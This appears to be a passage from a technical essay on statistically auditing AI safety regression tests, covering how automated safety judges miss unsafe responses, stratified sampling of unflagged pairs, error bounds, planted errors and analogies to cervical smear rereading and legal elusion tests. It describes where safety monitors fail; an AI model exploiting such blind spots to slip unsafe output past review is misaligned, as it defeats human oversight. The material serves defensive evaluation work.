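Reviewers can separate the two effects for the test as a whole by running each version twice, counting the flips between versions, and subtracting the average number of flips between two runs of the same version. For a single prompt, the expected remainder is (*q*₁ − *q*₀)², which is zero if the update changed nothing. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar practice in work on compressed models, where researchers report only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and software changes.

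Finding out *which* prompts changed takes more responses. With *k* responses from each version, the standard error of the difference in a prompt's unsafe rate is

√[(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) / *k*]

For the rise from 0.05 to 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 0.16 with ten responses and 0.08 with forty. The rise is then about 1.6 or 3.1 standard errors, so ten responses would often be too few to show whether the rate had changed. Most of the extra work is computation, because people need to read only the prompts where the rates seem to have moved.

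Cacioli compared single answers with sets of ten for the Llama update. Of the 329 questions whose single answer had flipped, 83 (25 percent) showed no reliable change across the sets. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 179 (42 percent) showed no flip in the single answer. The 25 percent is a share of the flipped questions, although the paper's summary calls it a share of the unchanged ones. Some of the 179 may also be noise, because Cacioli counted a shift of two answers in ten as reliable for every question, and a question that a model gets right half the time will often shift that much by chance.

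So the objection is right about single flips, and a developer should not block a release because one borderline prompt flipped once. But a prompt with inconsistent results can still be unsafe. If both versions give dangerous instructions on three runs in ten, the update didn't cause the problem, but about three in ten users who send that request will still get those instructions.

### Why five mild fixes do not offset one grave regression

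A net count gives every unsafe response the same weight. If a new version stops making five mildly insulting jokes but gives one set of usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the count improves by four.

The obvious remedy is to weight failures by severity. Bansal and colleagues used weights in their experiment, where a worker earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. With a weight of 1 for a mild failure and 25 for a grave one, the update above makes the score worse by 20 points instead of better by 4. But someone has to choose the weights, and with any finite weight, enough mild fixes can outweigh a grave failure. Here, 26 would outweigh the nerve agent failure. Reporting severity separately avoids this problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does so when it compares nine models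 with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell for five models and rose for four.

A release rule can also limit regressions regardless of how many items the new model fixes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues limited the negative flip rate to zero or to a fixed maximum. Even a change of random seed produces negative flips, so a limit of zero for every prompt would block almost any update.

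*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) applies the limit to groups of inputs instead. The old model stays unless tests show that the new one is no worse in each group. This is safer but gives up much of the improvement. In a simulation designed to suit it, the method allowed no harmful releases in 4,000 trials, but it kept only 8.5 percent of the available improvement with a sample size of 128 and 41.9 percent with 2,048.

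A safety team could combine these ideas. It would block a release if reviewers confirmed even one response in the gravest class, whether or not the old version had also given it. This rule would cover prompts where both versions' responses were judged unsafe, which delta-only review skips, but it would still miss a grave response that the judge called safe and nobody read. For each harm category, the team would also require evidence that the unsafe rate had not risen by more than a stated margin, using repeated responses to limit the noise. Only mild failures could offset one another, and only within a category.

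## How to sample the unchanged items in one release

People can find grave responses that the judge labeled safe only by reading responses with that label. They can't read them all, so they need a sample. One plan the FDA accepts for medical tests is to check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. This plan also works for safety regression tests. If every pair of responses had a known chance of selection, the team can estimate how many problems remain in the pairs nobody read.

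### The procedure

1. Reviewers read every changed item.
2. The team divides the unchanged items into strata, which are groups that it samples at different rates. Pairs that the judge flagged twice form one stratum. The team can split pairs that the judge passed twice by harm category, by how severe the harm would be, and by warning signs, such as a dissenting second judge or a new response that differs greatly from the old one.
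3. A random number generator draws pairs from every stratum. A minimum rate, say one pair in twenty, applies even where the team expects to find nothing.
4. Reviewers label both responses in each pair without seeing the verdicts or knowing which version wrote which response.
5. The team weights each finding by the inverse of its sampling probability and adds up the results. If reviewers read one pair in ten, each finding counts as ten.

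The team has to define the strata using information available before anyone reads the responses. At that point it can usually judge the severity of the request from the prompt, but it doesn't yet know the severity of the response. If 60 prompts ask for help with biological weapons, the team can read all 60 pairs.

A second judge may disagree with the first on only a few pairs. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on 400 responses. Llama Guard rated 338 safe, and a judge based on a DeepSeek model rated 13 of those unsafe. A team could read all 13 but would still need a random sample of the other 325, because two judges often miss the same unsafe responses.

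For the fourth step, changed and unchanged pairs should go into one shuffled queue so that reviewers don't know which responses the judge flagged. Having the same reviewer label both responses to a prompt helps keep the standard consistent, and separating the two in the queue helps keep the first label from influencing the second. Some reviewers will still recognise a version by its style.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate most when nearly all responses are safe. If reviewers read 200 of 1,840 pairs and wrongly call 1 percent of safe responses unsafe, they will make about two such mistakes among the new responses. Each mistake counts as 9.2 responses after weighting, so together they add about 18 to the estimated number of unsafe responses. Even experts disagree on more than 1 percent of difficult cases. In the web-browsing data that Li used, two experts gave the same label to 89.3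 percent of the 84 runs they both assessed. A second reviewer should therefore label the whole sample or a random part of it. Rechecking only the responses that the first reviewer called unsafe would correct false alarms but not unsafe responses that the first reviewer missed, which is the same flaw as in discrepant analysis.

### The estimates and their errors

Suppose stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ pairs and reviewers read *n*ₕ of them. Each pair had a probability *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ of selection, so its weight is *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ. Let *y* be the quantity of interest for a pair. For the level, *y* is 1 if the new response is truly unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For the change, *y* is +1 for a regression, −1 for a fix and 0 otherwise. With *ȳ*ₕ for the average of *y* among the pairs that reviewers read, and *s*ₕ² for its sample variance,

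**estimated total = Σ *N*ₕ *ȳ*ₕ**

**estimated variance = Σ *N*ₕ(*N*ₕ − *n*ₕ) *s*ₕ² / *n*ₕ**

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Dividing the total and the standard error by the number of prompts turns them into rates. A stratum that reviewers read completely adds nothing to the variance.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas to audit models' exam answers, stratified by how confident each model said it was. Most of the models were badly overconfident, but the estimates remained unbiased because the formulas use confidence only to sort answers into groups. A misleading warning sign in a safety test will likewise make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

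In the earlier example with 2,000 prompts, the judge passed both responses to 1,840 prompts. Those pairs hide 60 unsafe new responses and 40 unsafe old ones: 30 prompts got unsafe responses from both versions, 30 are masked regressions and 10 are masked fixes. Suppose reviewers read all 80 changed pairs, 20 of the 80 pairs that the judge flagged twice, and 200 of the 1,840. A fairly typical draw would look like this:

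| Stratum | Pairs | Read | Weight | Unsafe new responses found | Estimated number | Regressions and fixes found | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 80 | 80 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 and 30 | 0 |
| Flagged twice | 80 | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Passed twice | 1,840 | 200 | 9.2 | 7 | 64.4 | 4 and 1 | +27.6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | | 62 | 164.4 | 34 and 31 | +27.6 |

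The true number of unsafe new responses is 160, and the true change is +20. From this sample, the team would calculate standard errors of 23.7 for the number and 19.4 for the change, which give approximate 95 percent intervals of 118 to 211 and −10 to +66.

Delta-only review had put both versions at 120. If the release limit is 150, the new version no longer passes comfortably, because the best estimate is above the limit and the interval spans it. The audit has found four masked regressions that the developers can now fix, but it has not shown that the new version is worse than the old one.

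These intervals are rough because there were only seven findings among the pairs that the judge passed twice. For that stratum, the formula gives a range of 20 to 109 unsafe new responses, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 26 to 130.

Almost all of this precision comes from the random draw. Reviewers confirmed 62 unsafe new responses and left 1,700 pairs unread. If a reviewer had picked the 300 pairs by intuition, the team could conclude from these labels only that the true number is between 62 and 1,762.

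### How many pairs to read

A random sample of 200 of the 1,840 pairs will contain 6.5 unsafe new responses on average, and has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing none. The hidden change is +20, but an estimate from 200 pairs has a standard error of 18.1, nearly as large as the change itself. The team would have to read about 524 pairs to reduce the standard error to 10, and about 603 to halve it from 18.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would have to read about 807 pairs, or 44 percent of the stratum. A team therefore needs far fewer pairs to discover that its judge misses unsafe responses than to tell whether those misses hide a decline in safety.

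Reading the old and new responses to the same prompts reduces the standard error. If reviewers instead read new responses to one random set of 200 prompts and old responses to another, they would read just as much text, but the standard error would be 28.2. Separate samples add noise from the 30 prompts whose old and new responses are both unsafe, which cancel out in a paired comparison.

Li gives a formula for how many pairs to label in an audit that draws them at random from the whole test. In Li's example, two versions have different true outcomes on 25 percent of tasks, and their success rates differ by 5 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an audit needs 217 labelled pairs if the test has 300 tasks and 305 if it has 500. If the developer also wants to know about future tasks, the audit needs 778 pairs, more than either test contains.

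### Where to sample more heavily

A good warning sign can save much of this work. Suppose a sign marks 240 of the 1,840 pairs, and these contain 22 of the 30 masked regressions and 8 of the 10 masked fixes. The other 1,600 pairs contain the remaining 8 regressions and 2 fixes.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of labels so as to make the variance as small as possible. Each stratum gets a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of *y* within it:

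*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

The standard deviation of the change is about 0.35 among the marked pairs and 0.08 among the others. Multiplying each by the number of pairs in its group gives 84 and 126, so 80 of the 200 labels go to the marked pairs and 120 to the rest.

| How the team divides 200 labels | Marked pairs read | Other pairs read | Standard error of the hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
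| In proportion to size | 26 | 174 | 18.0 |
| Neyman allocation | 80 | 120 | 13.5 |
| Same numbers, but the sign turns out to be useless | 80 | 120 | 20.9 |
| Nearly everything to the marked pairs | 190 | 10 | 39.9 |

Without the warning sign, the team would need about 331 pairs to reach a standard error of 13.5. Stratifying helps almost not at all here unless the team also samples the strata at different rates.

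The last row shows why the sampling rate needs a minimum. With only 10 of the 1,600 unmarked pairs in the sample, a single masked regression among them would count as 160. About 94 percent of the time, the sample would contain none of the ten masked changes. Every pair that reviewers read in that stratum would then have the same value, so the variance formula would return a misleadingly small standard error.

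A real team doesn't know the standard deviations before the audit, so it has to guess them. For rare changes, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the share of pairs whose true label changed. If the team thinks the true label changed in one of every eight marked pairs, it can use √0.125, or about 0.35.

Several recent studies tested ways to guess how best to divide human labels among strata. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used automatic scores that estimated whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems, and assigned labels according to the uncertainty in those scores. Compared with proportional sampling, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the scores rated answers in the top stratum as almost certain to have support,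 so the method cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, but people found support for only 77 percent of those answers. The same mistake could leave too few human labels for pairs that a safety judge passes twice with high confidence.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got more consistent gains in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They had a smaller model answer each exam question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied. When allocating labels, they added a constant to each group's estimated standard deviation, so questions with no variation in the smaller model's answers still received labels. The method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error. An older approach that gave each question its own selection probability did not beat uniform sampling, because questions with tiny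 probabilities got very large weights. All the questions had answer keys, so the savings may be smaller for safety judgments about free text.

Sampling equal numbers from every stratum is a poor default. When Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on an exam from 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the best possible allocation. Using too many strata can also increase the error. In one comparison by Liu, Zou and colleagues, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 of them with only two labels each, and a coarser division gave a smaller error. A safety team with 200 labels would have too few per stratum if it split its pairs by a dozen harm categories, three levels of severity and two warning signs at once.

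Some sampling methods give certain items no chance of selection, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text labelling, describes one such method, which sends people only the texts on which a model is least confident. The study also describes a method that predicts where the model will err, samples in proportion to that prediction and mixes in 10 percent uniform sampling so that every text has some chance of selection.

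Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, apply a similar rule to decisions that arrive one after another. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. When a spot check finds an error, the algorithm raises the threshold so that the expert reviews more decisions. If the spot-check probability is 5 percent, each error found this way counts as 20. They tested the method on tasks that included screening harmful requests. The method limits the share of errors that escape review, but this guarantee weakens when errors are rare, as they usually are in a safety test.

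In active testing, a second model predicts the labels and guides the choice of items, and testers usually update it as true labels come in. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation by using a language model that works from examples in its prompt and is not updated. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines guided item selection with a model's predictions for a fixed set of test items. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) updates the model that guides the sampling as labels come in.

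Using early labels to set later sampling rates creates a new problem, because the first results then affect both which items people read next and how much each label counts. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried this in two rounds on the 19 question-answering systems. With cautious adjustments, it reduced the error for 17 systems compared with the score-based division, but the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. For a single release and a few hundred labels, it is simpler to fix the rates in advance and depart from proportional sampling only for signs that have proved useful before.

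### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers read *n* random pairs from a stratum and find no unsafe new response, the sample variance is zero and so is the calculated standard error. That doesn't mean the stratum is free of unsafe responses. The team should instead find the highest rate at which a clean sample would still be plausible. If a share *p* of the responses is unsafe, the chance of finding none is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives

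*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a sample of 200 contains no unsafe responses, we can be 95 percent confident that the unsafe rate is no higher than about 1.5 percent. For the stratum of 1,840, an exact calculation that accounts for sampling without replacement shows that up to 25 responses could still be unsafe.

The bound applies to the stratum the sample came from. If a team reads 100 cybersecurity pairs and 20 self-harm pairs and finds nothing, the bound is about 3 percent for cybersecurity but about 14 percent for self-harm. The combined figure of 3/120 would be valid only if the sample had the same mix of categories as the test.

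For the worst harms, even a good bound gives little reassurance. If exactly one of the 1,840 new responses contains usable instructions for a nerve agent, a random sample of 200 will miss it 89 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of reading that response, reviewers have to read 95 percent of the stratum, or 1,748 pairs. A team should therefore read every pair in its most serious categories when the number of prompts allows it.

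A harm can also be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to occur in use. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 200 will contain no unsafe responses 98 percent of the time, yet a million similar requests would produce about 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from apparently safe models are often rare in this way. It estimates their rates with importance sampling, which uses a deliberately unsafe model to produce harmful outputs more often, then weights each one by how likely the real model was to produce it. This reduces the number of responses a team has to generate, but an automated judge still has to recognise the harmful ones, and the estimate leaves out any it misses.

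### Measuring the judge's accuracy from the same sample

The team can also use the audit to estimate how often the judge misses unsafe responses, provided it applies the weights there too. In the worked example, reviewers confirmed 62 unsafe new responses, of which the judge had flagged 50, or 80.6 percent. Among the changed items alone, it had flagged 35 of 40, or 87.5 percent. Both figures are too high because reviewers read every changed pair but only about one in nine of the pairs that the judge passed twice, where most of its misses are. With the weights, the judge caught an estimated 95 of 164.4 unsafe responses, or 57.8 percent, compared with a true figure of 59.4 percent.

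Medical researchers call this distortion partial verification bias. It arises when they give the definitive test to only some patients, chosen partly by the result of the test under study, and then calculate accuracy from those patients alone. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let *N*₁ be the number of patients who test positive and *p*₁ the share of verified positives who have the disease, and let *N*₀ and *p*₀ be the same quantities for those who test negative. Then

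corrected sensitivity = *N*₁*p*₁ / (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₀*p*₀)

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through an example with a heart scan. Of 2,688 patients, 1,423 tested positive and 1,265 negative. Doctors checked the diagnosis with an invasive examination in only 471 patients, 30 percent of the positives and 3.5 percent of the negatives.

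| | Scan positive | Scan negative |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, with heart disease | 195 | 5 |
| Verified, without it | 232 | 39 |
| Never verified | 996 | 1,221 |

Among the verified patients, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5 percent, and cleared 39 of 271 healthy people, a specificity of 14.4 percent. The correction applies the disease rates among verified patients to everyone with the same scan result, which lowers sensitivity to 81.9 percent and raises specificity to 59.2 percent. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cases found among verified patients with negative scans, so its 95 percent interval runs from 68 to 93 percent. A safety audit has the same weakness, because its result depends on a few misses in a large stratum.

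The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors' decisions to verify did not depend on who was ill. This is doubtful in a hospital, where a doctor may order the examination because a patient looks unwell. Arifin and Yusof also applied a method that allows for such a link, and it gave a sensitivity of 71.2 percent and a specificity of 64.4 percent. Researchers can't tell from the data which assumption is right. An audit with a random draw avoids this problem because whether a response is unsafe has no effect on the draw. The team also knows every sampling probability, which medical researchers often have to estimate.

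Comparisons of two screening tests show what happens without such a sample. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy*, studied cancer trials in which everyone takes both tests. People with a suspicious result on either test have a biopsy. Those with two unremarkable results, the double negatives, have one only if symptoms appear later, and otherwise count as healthy. The cancers missed this way can make the worse test look better. The proposed correction estimates the missed cancers by assuming that test scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. It reduced wrong decisions in some simulated trials, but researchers can't easily check the assumption among people who never had a biopsy. A safety team that waits for users to report harm after release has a similar problem, but before release it can draw pairs from its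 own double negatives and read them.

The team could also use its labels to measure the judge's error rates and correct the judge's score, instead of estimating the unsafe rate directly. When Choi and colleagues compared the two methods, only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs needed fewer human labels with the judge on a text exam, even under idealized conditions, and none did on an exam with images.

### Prediction-powered inference

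Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few true labels with many verdicts. It starts from the judge's result for every prompt and uses the labelled sample to correct it. For a comparison of two versions, let *d* be the true change on a prompt and *z* the change according to the verdicts, both +1, 0 or −1. The estimated change in the unsafe rate is

**λ × (average of *z* over all prompts) + (average of *d* − λ*z* over the labelled prompts)**

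The formula does not use the judge's verdicts when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it takes the judge's result in full and adds the average error that reviewers found. The tuned version, PPI++, sets λ according to how closely the verdicts follow the true labels. For any λ fixed in advance, a random sample makes the estimate unbiased even if the judge's errors depend on the version, though a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

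In the 2,000-prompt example, suppose reviewers read 300 pairs drawn at random from the whole test. The standard error of the change is 23.8 with the reviewers' labels alone, 18.4 with λ = 1 and 17.6 with the best λ, 0.75. The stratified plan, also with 300 pairs, has a standard error of 18.1. The results are close because both methods use the same verdicts from the judge. Among pairs that the judge passed twice, *z* is always zero, so prediction-powered inference can't reduce the standard error further once the team has stratified by verdict. It could still help within a stratum if the judge gives probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts.

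In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch and Maynez (2024) combined the two methods and found that strata can tighten the intervals considerably, especially when the judge is better on some kinds of item than on others. Experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues suggest that adding a linear correction to strata helps little. After they divided items into ten groups by score, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0 to 5.3 percent.

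Li simulated audits for the coding agents and web-browsing agents described earlier. Each audit drew 80 tasks and used the true outcomes of both versions. The table gives the average width of the 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates, in percentage points:

| Method | Coding agents | Web-browsing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
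| Prediction-powered, tuned | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Labels alone, with extra changed items | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On the coding tasks, tuning the judge's weight made the interval 5 percent narrower than using labels alone, while trusting the judge fully made it a third wider. The judges' verdicts about which tasks had changed correlated only weakly with the real changes (median 0.21). For the web agents, the median correlation was 0.46 and the tuned interval was 13 percent narrower. The correlation is 0.67 in the invented example with 2,000 prompts, so the judge's verdicts are unusually helpful there.

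The intervals from labels alone contained the true coding difference in 94.3 percent of simulated audits, and the tuned intervals contained it in 94.1 percent. Intervals from the judge's verdicts without any labels contained it for only 80 percent of the comparisons. Very small audits are less reliable. With 20 coding tasks, the tuned intervals contained the true difference 89.5 percent of the time, partly because the method chooses λ from the same few labels. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

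The audit therefore matters far more than the choice of formula. But the interval is 14 or 15 points wide, or about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so a sample of 80 pairs can detect a judge that is badly wrong about an update but will miss most moderate regressions.

### When extra effort on changed items pays

In Li's simulations, oversampling changed items did not improve precision on the coding tasks and improved it modestly for the web agents. The main reason to read all the changed items is to find faults. In the 2,000-prompt example, 30 of the 80 changed pairs are real regressions, compared with 1 in 61 of the pairs that the judge passed twice. A team that wants a list of things to repair before release should start with the changed items.

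Reading all 80 changed items reduces precision only slightly. With a budget of 280 pairs to divide between the changed items and the pairs that passed both times, Neyman allocation would assign about 57 to the changed items and 223 to the others, giving a standard error of 17.7 for the change. Reading all 80 changed items and 200 of the others gives a standard error of 18.1.

Changed items also need review because a change in verdict is weak evidence of a change in safety. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Llama Guard's verdict went from unsafe to safe on 252 prompts after the new training. A second judge also rated the new response safe in 246 of these cases, but it found the same change from unsafe to safe in only 146, or 58 percent. A manual inspection suggested that the second judge had a stricter standard for calling a response unsafe. People would have to label the responses to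 determine how many of the changes were real fixes.

When an update changes thousands of verdicts, like the 2,300 in the earlier example of a compressed model, reading every changed pair could take up all the review time and leave none for the unchanged items. The team can then sample the changed items as another stratum. Reading a random 400 would let the team estimate what share are real regressions to within about 5 percentage points, and reviewers could still read every changed item in the most serious categories.

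## Auditing across releases and with planted errors

An audit of 200 of the 1,840 pairs that the judge passed twice leaves 1,640 unread, and the next release brings new responses to all of those prompts. A team that audits every release can plan its samples as a series so that people eventually read responses to every prompt.

### A rotating sample

The team shuffles the 1,840 prompts once and takes the next 200 on the list at each release. Nine releases cover 1,800 prompts, and the tenth covers the last 40 and then the first 160 again. Each batch is a random sample, so the earlier estimates still work. If the team made a fresh draw each time instead, about 32 percent of the prompts would still be unread after ten releases. When a prompt joins the stratum because its verdicts have changed, the team inserts it at a random place among those still to come. The people who train the model should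 not see the list, or they could concentrate on the prompts that are due.

Widespread faults show up sooner than isolated ones. If an update causes 30 masked regressions, as in the 2,000-prompt example, the next batch has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one. If a fault affects a single prompt, about five releases will pass on average before that prompt is reviewed, and reviewers will find the fault then only if the model still has it.

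People who design labour-force surveys have to decide how much of the sample to keep from one round to the next. The US Current Population Survey interviews a household for four months, leaves it out for eight and then interviews it for four more, so three-quarters of the households in any month were also in the sample the month before. Interviewing the same households again measures change well because lasting differences between households cancel out. Bringing in new households spreads the burden of being interviewed and covers more of the population.

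A safety team can reduce the amount of reading by keeping prompts from one release to the next, because reviewers already labeled the old responses to those prompts when they were new in the previous audit. The table uses the numbers from the 2,000-prompt example, with 200 prompts per batch. The third column assumes that reviewers read only the new responses and that the team compares the result with the previous audit.

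| Prompts kept from the last batch | Releases until every prompt has had a turn | Standard error of the hidden change | Responses to read if every prompt needs both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 29.2 | 400 |
| Half | 18 | 24.3 | 300 |
| Three-quarters | 34 | 21.4 | 250 |
| All | Never | 18.1 | 200 |

If reviewers supply both labels for every prompt, the standard error is 18.1 in every row. Replacing the whole batch and reading both responses therefore covers prompts fastest and measures change best, but it requires twice as much reading as a fixed batch.

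Survey statisticians have also found that people's answers shift the longer they stay in a survey. Something similar happens in safety tests if developers repair the faults that an audit finds. Responses to the prompts already audited become safer than the rest, so a new batch of unread prompts makes the whole test look worse than it is, while reusing the same batch makes it look better. The team can check for this bias by reading the new responses to a few prompts from earlier batches.

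### When a label expires

A true label applies to one response under one version of the safety policy. The team should store it with the exact text, the date, the policy version and the reviewer's name. The label carries over to the next model's response only if the two texts are identical.

The team also needs a date for each prompt, showing when a person last read a response to it. A prompt with four safe verdicts and no human reader would then show "never" instead of an apparently clean history. Reasonable rules for expiry are:

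- A response's label expires when the policy for its category changes or another reviewer disagrees with it.
- A prompt's last reading expires after ten releases, or after one release in the most serious categories.

An expired label may still be right, but the team should not use it to test a judge or support a safety claim until someone has reread the item.

A new finding can also be a reason to recheck old labels. US federal regulations (42 CFR 493.1274) require this of laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. When a patient has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any of her negative specimens from the past five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report. Similarly, a safety team that discovers a masked regression can read the stored responses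 to the same prompt from earlier releases to find out when the problem began.

### Planted errors

A random sample of pairs that the judge passed twice shows what the judge missed, but it contains few unsafe responses. To get more, the team can write unsafe responses and mix them with the real ones, which is mutation testing applied to the judge. The planted responses go through the same instructions, judge and grading code as the others, and the team removes them before it calculates the score.

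If the judge flags 30 of 50 planted responses, its catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 72 percent. Fifty cases are enough to identify a poor judge, but narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 370.

The team also needs to plant safe responses, since a judge that flags everything would catch all 50 unsafe ones. A judge that flags 30 of the 50 unsafe responses and 25 of their 50 safe counterparts can barely tell them apart. Ghafouri's clinical study also included 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges were not just reacting to the editing.

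Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones. People who write them tend to think of obvious violations and usually leave out cases on which reviewers disagree. The natural errors that cause trouble are the ones the judge already missed. In the 2,000-prompt example, the judge correctly flags 95 of the new version's 160 unsafe responses, or 59 percent. If it caught 45 of 50 planted cases, a team that relied on this 90 percent rate would estimate the number of unsafe responses at 95/0.9, or about 106.

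Specially built test sets can also understate a change. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a judge, scores became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on their 48 chosen proposals and by 0.73 on the wider collection. The two judges disagreed about whether a proposal met the acceptance threshold in 12.5 percent of the chosen cases and 33 percent of the wider collection.

A team can make planted cases more realistic by making the smallest possible changes to the new version's own responses, or by modelling the cases on misses from earlier audits. It should keep most of the set from one release to the next, so that a change in the catch rate reflects a change in the judge, and it should never use the set to tune the judge. Even a perfect score on a realistic set measures only the judge, not how many unsafe responses the release contains.

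### Rereading negative smears

Most cervical smears look normal, and a missed abnormality usually gets no further attention until the next test. US regulation therefore requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases their screeners read as negative. The selection must be random but also include patients with a higher than average risk. The laboratory must finish the second reading before it reports those patients' results, and it must compare each screener's record with its overall figures. A safety audit could copy all of these rules, with the usual weights for the oversampled cases.

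The evidence suggests that the 10 percent rule finds few errors. Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of rapid review, in which a second person looks briefly at every slide that the first reader did not call positive. Rapid review found abnormalities on 0.18 percent of slides and high-grade lesions on 0.02 percent. Fully rereading a random tenth of the slides is more sensitive per slide, but it would find 4.7 times fewer abnormalities and 7.9 times fewer high-grade lesions. For 100,000 slides, that means about 38 extra abnormalities instead of 180, and two or three high-grade lesions instead of 20.

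These ratios imply that the quick look found about 47 percent of the abnormalities and 79 percent of the high-grade lesions that a full rereading of every slide would have found. Wales adopted rapid review of all negative and inadequate slides, at 60 seconds each. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, at least two laboratories there had tested the method by mixing known positive slides in with those for review.

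Rapid review is clearly better for finding errors, but it misses an unknown share of them, so it can't replace the random sample as a measurement. Skimming 1,840 new responses for a minute each would take about 31 hours, roughly as long as reading 200 pairs for nine minutes each. A reviewer may recognise instructions for a weapon in a minute, but is unlikely to notice a skipped check in a long agent run. A team that wants to skim should first use planted cases to find out which harms its reviewers can recognise at that speed.

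### The elusion test in legal document review

In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. Software searches or ranks the collection, and lawyers read only part of it. To check what they missed, they can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In a summary of one court decision, the law firm Sidley describes a broader test that also samples documents lawyers had read and rejected.

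That decision came in a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan. According to the ruling, published by FindLaw, one company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The elusion rate was therefore about 0.08 percent, which implies that about 493 of the discarded documents were relevant, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 60 to 1,780. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the company had already found.

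The sample size is customary in the field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, and remarks on an "odd fixation" with the number. Two percent of this pile would be nearly 12,000 documents, so that margin is too wide to be useful when relevant documents are so rare.

The main criticism is that the usual test samples only the unread pile and trusts every label that people have already given. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by a trade association for legal document specialists, Douglas Forrest gives an invented example with five million documents:

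| Group | Documents | Truly relevant, according to samples |
|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted as relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test, which samples only the last group, suggests that the review found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76 percent. Samples from all three groups show that the review found 225,000 of 605,000, or 37 percent.

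Real reviews have produced gaps of this size. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues had ten barristers review 169,000 documents from a lawsuit over a failed insurance company. Their 2024 paper, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, concluded that elusion tests gave inconsistent and improbably high results. Forrest reports that, for one category of documents, the estimated share of relevant material the barristers had found was 91 percent using the elusion test but 55 percent using samples from all groups. He also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave with figures of 100 and 64 percent. The critics have interests here, since Forrest advises plaintiffs and two of O'Halloran's co-authors developed a rival review tool. But the flaw follows from the arithmetic, and in April 2025 a US magistrate judge rejected an elusion-only plan and ordered samples from the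 full collection.

A safety team that already samples every stratum should therefore also recheck some of the responses that reviewers cleared in earlier audits.

Lewis and colleagues also warn against repeating an elusion test until it passes, because the pass may only reflect a lucky sample. Suppose 1 percent of a large stratum is unsafe and the rule is to release if 200 random responses contain nothing unsafe. A single sample will pass 13 percent of the time. A team that repairs the few faults it finds and draws again, up to five samples in total, will pass about half the time, even though the stratum has hardly changed.

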